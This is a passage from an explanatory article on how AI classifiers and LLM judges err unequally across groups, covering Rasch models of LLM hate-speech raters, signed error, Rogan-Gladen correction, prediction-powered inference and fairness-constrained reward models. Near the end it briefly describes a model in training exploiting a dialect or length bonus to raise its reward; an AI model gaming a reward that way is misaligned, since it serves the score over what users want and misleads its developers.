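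This is the conflict that Darlington described for exams, and it generally disappears only if the classifier makes no errors or toxic comments are equally common in both groups. It also affects how a classifier should treat the word "gay". If comments with that word are more often toxic, a classifier that uses it may give more accurate probabilities, but people who write harmless comments about being gay will then lose more of them. Moderators deciding which flags to trust need a flag to be equally likely to be correct for every group, while people whose harmless comments are removed have more reason to care about false positives.

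### Comparing equally hateful comments

Another weakness of error rates is that they treat all harmless comments alike. If harmless comments about one group are more often borderline, a classifier will flag more of them even if it treats equally hateful comments the same.

Test designers avoid this by comparing cases at the same level of the quality they want to measure. An exam question shows differential item functioning if equally able students from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Similarly, a classifier shows it if it flags equally hateful comments about different groups at different rates. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 mild comments about Muslims and 10 of 100 equally mild comments about Christians. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (10/90), or 2.25. If it also flags 90 of 100 severe comments about Muslims and 80 of 100 equally severe comments about Christians, the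 ratio is again 2.25. Psychologists call this uniform differential functioning because the ratio is constant. If the ratio changed with the level of hatefulness, the differential functioning would be non-uniform.

This reverses Cleary's regression test, which compares the true values of cases with equal scores. An analyst can't observe hatefulness directly, but can estimate it from several ratings of the same comment.

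### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how hateful comments are and how raters differ at the same time. Suppose raters answer several questions about each comment, such as whether it is insulting, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model predicts the odds that a rater gives answer *k* rather than the answer one step below it:

log-odds(*k* rather than *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

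| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ, comment severity | How hateful the comment is |
| δ, item difficulty | How hateful a comment must be before raters agree with this question |
| α, rater severity | How much this rater requires before giving a higher answer |
| τ, category threshold | How hard it is to move up to answer *k* from the one below |
| β, rater-by-group term | How much more this rater requires when the comment targets a particular group |

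A high θ makes the more hateful answer more likely, while a high value of any other term makes it less likely. "Severity" can be confusing because a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

Suppose a comment has a θ of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.3, the rater has a severity of −0.5 and the threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" is 0.2. Without a group term, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, so a rater who gives one of those two answers has a 73% chance of choosing "strongly agree". Differential rater functioning subtracts a group term, β, from the log-odds. If β is 0.4 for the group that the comment targets, the log-odds fall to 0.6 and the chance to 65%.

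Because the terms are added together, a rater's severity in the model is the same for every question and every level of hatefulness, unless the analyst includes terms such as β.

### Nine language models on a human scale

Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol applied this model to language models in *Rating the Raters*, published in August 2026. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is negative or disrespectful to whether it calls for violence or genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions.

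Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated the comments' severity and the questions' difficulty from the human ratings alone. They then held those values fixed while estimating the models' severities and category thresholds, which put the models on the scale set by the human ratings.

On a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, all nine models flagged more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 came closest to people, with a severity of −0.18 (lower values mean a model flags more readily). GPT-OSS 120B had a severity of −0.76, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Llama 3.3 flagged most readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index.

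These severities partly depend on the prompt. When the question order was reversed, with genocide first, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag. For GPT-OSS, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking each question separately made MiniMax M2.5 much more likely to flag, moving its severity from −0.40 to −1.03, a larger change than the original gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS.

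The models also answered some questions differently from people. All nine were more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than their general severity predicted, but mostly less likely to label it as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. A platform's effective threshold could therefore depend on whether it asks the same model if a post is hate speech or if it dehumanises anyone.

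### Which groups did the models treat differently?

To test for group differences, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of the human raters agreed on a single target. They estimated a β for each combination of the nine models and 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 were significant. Even at a significance threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone would produce only about 13 significant results.

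| Target of the comment | Models' readiness to flag, relative to their general severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | Higher in all nine models |
| Jewish people | Higher in most models |
| Gay people | Lower in most models |
| Black people | Lower in the more capable models, higher in the less capable ones |

Llama 3.3 and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target's identity.

The result for gay people does not necessarily contradict Hartmann and colleagues, who found that moderation services gave higher scores to sentences with the word "gay". Their swapped sentences included many neutral mentions, whereas the comments here were directed at a group or about it, and a classifier can score neutral mentions too high and attacks too low. The systems were also different, and β is relative to each model's general severity. A model with a severity of −0.5 and a β of 0.2 for gay people would still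 flag comments about them more readily than the median human.

### What the human scale assumes

Fixing the comments' severity at the values from human ratings assumes that people rated comments about every group by the same standard. If their ratings placed comments about Muslims 0.3 too low on the severity scale, a model that judged every comment correctly would have a β of −0.3 for Muslims, and its odds of choosing a more hateful answer would seem 35% too high. So a bias in the human raters or in the models, which may share training data, could explain why all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily.

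The human scale may depend on which groups the annotators came from. The Rasch model corrects for raters who are generally severe or lenient, but the human scale has no term for raters who treat one target group differently. In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues reported that annotators in the same corpus labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with.

The split over Black people is better evidence about the models. All nine were compared with the same human values, so a bias in those values would push every β in the same direction. Such a bias could make all the models look too lenient or all look too strict, but it couldn't explain why they differ from one another.

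The method also assumes that each question is as difficult for models as for people, which the results for "hate speech" and "dehumanise" contradict. If comments about one group are more often extreme, the models' tendency to agree less often with the most extreme questions could look like leniency towards attacks on that group. Including terms for both questions and groups in the same equation would help separate these effects.

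### Why agreement among the models wasn't enough

A developer without human ratings might build the scale from the models' ratings and check whether they agree. Sachdeva and Boudol tried this too. The resulting scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. On whether a comment called for violence, the models' ratings agreed more closely than people's did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 against 0.70. But agreement among models can't reveal a bias that they all share.

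The answer scale also failed for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, although the models' agreement didn't show it. On a working scale, each threshold τ is higher than the one before, so each answer in turn becomes the most likely one as comments get more hateful. For these questions, the models' thresholds were out of order, so at least one middle answer was never the most likely, whatever the comment. Models can agree even when this happens. In an extreme case, they might all answer "strongly disagree" for the same comments and "strongly agree" for the rest, so their agreement could be perfect even though the three answers in between measured nothing.

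People had trouble with some of the same questions. The genocide question had already been reduced from five answers to two in the corpus because the human thresholds didn't work either. A developer can also merge neighbouring answers for a model until the thresholds are in order, but the answers that need merging may differ from those for people.

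## What does unequal error do to results, and can it be corrected?

Many studies use a classifier or an LLM judge to compare groups, for example to test whether a chatbot gives harmful answers more often in Swahili than in English. The grader's mistakes distort the comparison to the extent that they raise or lower one group's total more than another's, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

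### Signed error

Let *p* be the true share of positive cases in a group, such as harmful answers. The grader correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of these as positive, where FNR is its false-negative rate. It also wrongly labels a share FPR, its false-positive rate, of the negative cases as positive. The share it reports is therefore

measured share = (1 − FNR)·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*)

Subtracting *p* gives the signed error, in which false positives and false negatives offset each other:

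signed error = FPR·(1 − *p*) − FNR·*p*

When a study compares two groups, the error in the measured difference equals the difference between the groups' signed errors. If both groups have a signed error of 0.10, each group's figure is 10 points too high, but the measured difference between them is correct.

A grader with the same error rates in two groups can still bias their results by different amounts. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.10 and the false negative rate is 0.05 in both groups, but the true shares of positives are 0.2 and 0.6. The expected measured shares are then 0.27 and 0.61, so the grader overstates the first group's share by 0.07 and the second's by 0.01.

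| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Signed error | 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.10 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Measured share | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The measured difference is 0.06 too small because Group 1 has more negative cases and so more chances for false positives. When error rates are equal, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by 1 − FPR − FNR, here 0.85. A real difference will therefore look smaller than it is, but none will appear where none exists, and the direction will be right unless the grader is worse than chance.

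Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose 45% of answers in one language and 40% in another are harmful, and the grader misses 5% of harmful answers in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in the first language and 20% in the second, it will report harmful-answer rates of 45.5% and 50%.

The same problem affects studies that relate a grader's labels to several variables at once. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that regression estimates are unbiased only if the grader's errors average zero for every combination of those variables. In a regression on language and length, that means short Hindi answers, long Hindi answers and so on. (An error that is the same everywhere is harmless to the comparisons, because it changes only the intercept.)

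### An effect that mostly disappeared

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured this distortion in a study of whether pressure makes chatbots invent facts. Six language models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. An automatic grader labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using simple rules for clear cases and an LLM judge for the rest. The same formula applies, although the groups in this study are prompts rather than people or languages.

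Crayton checked the grader's labels against reference labels for 288 responses, 48 from each condition. The grader's F1 score, pooled across conditions, was 0.916. F1 combines the share of the grader's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The table uses Crayton's names for the conditions, and I calculated the F1 score for each condition from the published counts.

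| Condition | False positives | Missed positives | F1 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 0 of 27 | 0.89 | +14.6 points |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 0 of 20 | 0.89 | +10.4 points |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0.88 | +4.2 points |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 0 of 23 | 0.98 | +2.1 points |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 0 of 28 | 0.98 | +2.1 points |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 3 of 10 | 0.78 | −4.2 points |

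False-positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%. Separate F1 scores wouldn't have shown the problem, since three conditions had almost the same F1 but signed errors between 4 and 15 points.

Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of responses, each pair from the same model and question. The automatic grader was accurate enough for one of the three comparisons but badly misleading for another. With the grader's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty in the model's knowledge produced unsupported claims 9.3 points more often than a neutral request to reconsider. With the reference labels, the difference was only 2.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval included zero (−3.2 to 7.8). A second effect shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 but remained significant, and a third hardly changed (−16.3 and −16.7).

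The reference raters were also language models, so the study shows that two kinds of automated grading disagree, but not that the reference labels are right. A second LLM rater also estimated the first effect at 2.3 points, but it could share the first rater's mistakes. The false-positive rates didn't differ significantly across the six conditions (*p* = 0.11), so chance may explain much of their range. The matched comparison, which is better evidence, showed that the automatic grader overstated the first effect by 7.0 points relative to the main reference rater (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

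The choice of cases also matters. On a separate sample that deliberately included many difficult responses, the same grader's F1 was only 0.669.

A grader that combines rules with an LLM judge can also have unequal error because it sends a larger share of answers to the judge in some languages than in others. Suppose the rules have no signed error and the judge has a signed error of +10 points in every language. If 20% of English answers and 60% of Hindi answers go to the judge, the grader's signed error will be +2 points in English and +6 in Hindi.

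### Working backwards from the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this distortion in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the equation for the measured share gives

*p* = (measured share − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

In the example with true shares of 0.2 and 0.6, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.2 and (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.6. To apply it to subgroups, an analyst would:

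1. Have people label a sample from each subgroup.
2. Estimate the grader's FPR and FNR separately in each subgroup.
3. Run the grader on all the remaining cases and apply the formula within each subgroup.
4. Subtract one corrected share from the other, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the measured shares.

Small audits fail at the last step. Crayton tried the correction on the effect that had shrunk from 11.3 points to 7.0. The grader had found unsupported claims in 51.0% of responses to the confidence prompt and 39.7% of responses to the neutral one. The corrected shares were 40.3% and 37.2%, a difference of about 3 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 14.6-point decrease to a 19.7-point increase.

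The false-positive rate for the confidence prompt came from only 28 responses, 5 of which the grader wrongly flagged. If it had wrongly flagged one more, the corrected difference would have been about half a point. Labelling all 300 matched pairs gave a much narrower interval, from 2.1 to 11.8 points.

The correction divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more this division magnifies uncertainty in the numerator, so the correction is least precise in the subgroups where the grader is worst and correction is most needed.

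In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the correction is worth using. If people have labelled 200 answers, an analyst could ignore the grader and report the share that people accepted. The corrected estimate is more precise than that share only if the grader is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it has equal error rates on good and bad answers. This threshold applies in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. On pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven LLM judges they tested was accurate enough.

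Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected share in that example is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the average interval for a model's win rate was 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the signed error directly:

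estimate = grader's average on unlabelled cases − average of (grader's label − human label) on labelled cases

Suppose a judge accepts 61% of unlabelled Hindi answers. On a random sample of Hindi answers that people have also labelled, its acceptance rate is 3 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate that people would accept 58% of the unlabelled answers. An analyst would repeat this for each language, using separate human labels.

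A later version weights the grader by a number λ:

estimate = human average on labelled cases + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled cases − grader's average on labelled cases)

This is the original method when λ = 1, and the estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ falls towards zero in a subgroup where the grader is little better than guessing.

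Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered estimates are more precise than Rogan-Gladen ones. To see how much this matters, suppose half the answers in a subgroup are good, and a grader accepts 30% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. People label 200 answers and the grader labels a very large number. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these widths:

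| Method | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 14 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 18 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 12 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 11 points |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the grader. The best prediction-powered estimate is as precise as one from 320 human labels, which usefully reduces the labeling needed but does not replace it. A comparison of two such subgroups, with 200 labels in each, would still have an interval more than 15 points wide.

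Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan-Gladen works even if the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the group being corrected, provided the error rates are the same. In the example with equal error rates, the signed error was 0.01 in the group with a true share of 0.6 and 0.07 in the group with a true share of 0.2. An analyst who used prediction-powered inference to correct the second group with the first group's labels would estimate 0.27 − 0.01 = 0.26, when the truth is 0.20.

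Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested prediction-powered inference on groups of people who may legitimately disagree. They used GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings to estimate how offensive each age group found a set of comments. They also tried an adaptive version that collects more ratings from groups where the model's errors seem largest. The table shows the estimates' average distance from the group's true mean, in percentage points.

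| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| Prediction-powered, random sample | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered, adaptive sample | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Correction removed most of the error in every group. The adaptive version is less convincing, because it improved the oldest group's estimate by 0.4 points but worsened the youngest group's by 4.9. The youngest group lost only about 2 of its 87 ratings, so having fewer ratings can't explain its worse estimate. The method weights each rating by how unlikely it was to be collected, which can make estimates noisier. On politeness, the adaptive version helped the oldest group more, reducing the error from 13.6 points to 11.2, but that group supplied only 9 to 12 of the 200 ratings.

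### Borrowing error rates from another group

Labelling a sample in every subgroup is expensive, so an analyst may estimate error rates once and use them for all subgroups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when estimating how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviewers, but it also applied the resulting error rates to pairs of human reviewers. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

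Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar assumption on exam questions with known answers. Fiedler used Mistral Large as the judge to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
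| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's labels ranked it well behind Qwen, and correcting the labels with shared error rates made this error much larger. The judge's Youden's J in biology was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

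Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference in J between groups, before anyone relies on a correction. This would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero even though the shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence.

Even the prediction-powered estimate was 10 points too high in biology. The method is unbiased over repeated random samples, so the error probably came from an unlucky set of labelled questions. An estimate using a second judge was too high by almost as much. This fits the explanation, because a weak judge leaves both estimates dependent on the human labels.

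### Fairness constraints in reward-model training

These methods correct averages but leave individual scores unchanged. An estimate that 58% of Hindi answers are good doesn't show which of the answers the grader rejected were good, so it can't help a developer who uses the grader to filter text or train a model.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change how the reward model learns instead. Their method, FARO, adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry training when the results differ too much between demographic groups, and increases the penalty for as long as the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. The developer picks one of three constraints, all based on the probability that the reward model gives to the response people actually preferred:

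| Constraint | What must be similar across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of this probability |
| Equalized odds | The average over pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and the average over pairs that it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average among cases that share a permitted attribute, such as age |

None of these guarantees equal accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's. In both groups, it gives the preferred response an average probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. This satisfies equalized odds as Choi and colleagues define it, because their definition compares the model's confidence given whether it was right. The usual definition compares error rates given the true label.

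Demographic parity would detect that gap, since the overall averages are 0.76 and 0.64, but it can miss others. A reward model that is right 90% of the time with moderate confidence (0.75 when right and 0.35 when wrong) has the same overall average, 0.71, as one that is right 70% of the time with high confidence (0.86 when right and 0.36 when wrong).

Choi and colleagues trained three small models on PRISM, the dataset of preferences from 75 countries, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown". The table shows how strongly the models' answers to those questions leaned towards stereotypes, where 0 means no bias.

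| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points. In another test, the reward models picked the best of ten generated responses to prompts that mention various identities. With the equalized-odds constraint, the chosen responses from Gemma were on average 19% as toxic as its ordinary ones, while those from the other two models were still more than 90% as toxic.

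The paper compares its BBQ results with those of the original language models, not with those of reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data. Avoiding stereotypes is also a different goal from predicting every group's preferences equally well. The paper reports how much the constrained gaps shrank, but not how accurately the reward models predicted each group's choices.

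Small groups get the weakest protection. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gaps can exceed the tolerance, but part of that limit grows as the smallest group shrinks. If that group has a hundredth as many comparisons, that part is ten times as large. The constraint also can't help a group that the data doesn't identify.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method that needs neither group labels nor human judgements. It has four steps:

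1. The judge scores a set of answers.
2. The developer changes the answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as their formatting, and measures how much the scores move.
3. The method shrinks all scores towards a central value.
4. It adds a small amount of random noise.

The adjustment guarantees that a change of the kind tested has a probability of at most δ of moving the scores by more than a chosen amount, τ. Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on 500 questions from a chatbot benchmark, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The adjusted scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

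A developer could use dialect or language as the change in the second step. The guarantee would then limit how far a score moves when the dialect changes, but mainly by shrinking all differences between scores. Even a judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it. If the method shrinks scores to a tenth of their original spread, a one-point penalty on dialect answers becomes 0.1 points, and a three-point difference in quality becomes 0.3. Apart from the noise, the ranking stays the same, so a dialect answer that ranked too low still does.

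With these settings, the formula requires the typical score movement after shrinking to be below 0.035 points. If reformatting an answer typically moves its score by one point, the method must shrink the scores to less than 1/28 of their original spread. The noise doesn't help meet this requirement, since the paper's theorem limits only how large the noise can be.

A high correlation with the original ranking is also ambiguous evidence, because the original ranking contains the bias. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the method's guarantee does not cover accuracy and can mislead if the developer has not measured a larger source of bias. The method could still be useful as a warning, because if a judge's scores need drastic shrinking, small differences between them are not trustworthy.

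### Adjusting scores by group

The most direct remedy is to adjust each group's scores, for example by adding a point to group B's predictions if its human marks are a point higher than predicted. No adjustment can satisfy every idea of fairness, because equalizing error rates conflicts with making a score mean the same thing for every group.

The developer first has to know who belongs to which group, and guessing introduces new errors. Suppose a tool assigns people to two equally large groups and is right 80% of the time for both. One-fifth of the people in each predicted group then belong to the other group, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which examines how language models infer demographic groups from names, explains that this mixing shrinks gaps towards zero when there are two groups. With more groups, or when a model refuses to classify some names,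 the measured gap can move in either direction.

The mistakes are also systematic. A common American method infers race from surname and neighbourhood. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) cites evidence that this method disproportionately classifies members of minorities in wealthier and more educated areas as White. Using language models instead nearly halved the link between such errors and neighbourhood status for Black voters in three states. An adjustment based on either method would still tend to keep missing the same kinds of people.

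Asking people for their group avoids guessing but gives them an incentive to misstate it. If being in group B adds a point to a score, anyone near the pass mark gains by claiming to be in B. Suppose group A needs no adjustment, but its members make up a third of the people who say they are in B. The average adjustment that B appears to need then falls from 1 point to 0.67, so a developer who updates the figure will give the real members of B too little.

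During training, a model can exploit a score adjustment that depends on the text of its answers. If a developer adds 1 point to answers in a dialect to offset a penalty of only 0.7, training will reward the model for using the dialect even when the user would prefer standard English. An adjustment based on the user's group or the prompt's language is safer in this respect because the model can't change either.

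The law may also forbid the adjustment. The US Employment Service used to report scores on its aptitude test as percentiles within an applicant's own racial group, which was known as race-norming. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when separate adjustments would make predictions more accurate, so it rules out what Hunter and Schmidt call unqualified individualism. An employer whose automated grader underpredicted one racial group's performance could not correct the error by adding points to that group's scores.

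The ban covers employment tests, so it doesn't stop a chatbot developer from setting a separate safety threshold for Ukrainian. It is less clear how the ban applies to a hiring model that uses group membership during training, as FARO does, but not when scoring applicants.

A developer can sometimes avoid group labels by correcting for the feature that causes the gap. In the earlier example, an LLM judge underpredicted human ratings of Hindi answers by 0.4 points only because it undervalued length and the Hindi answers were longer. Adding half a point per 100 words to every answer would close that gap without identifying the language. It would also correct the scores of long English answers, which a bonus for Hindi would leave too low. But in training, a length bonus would push the model to write longer answers, whether or not they are better.
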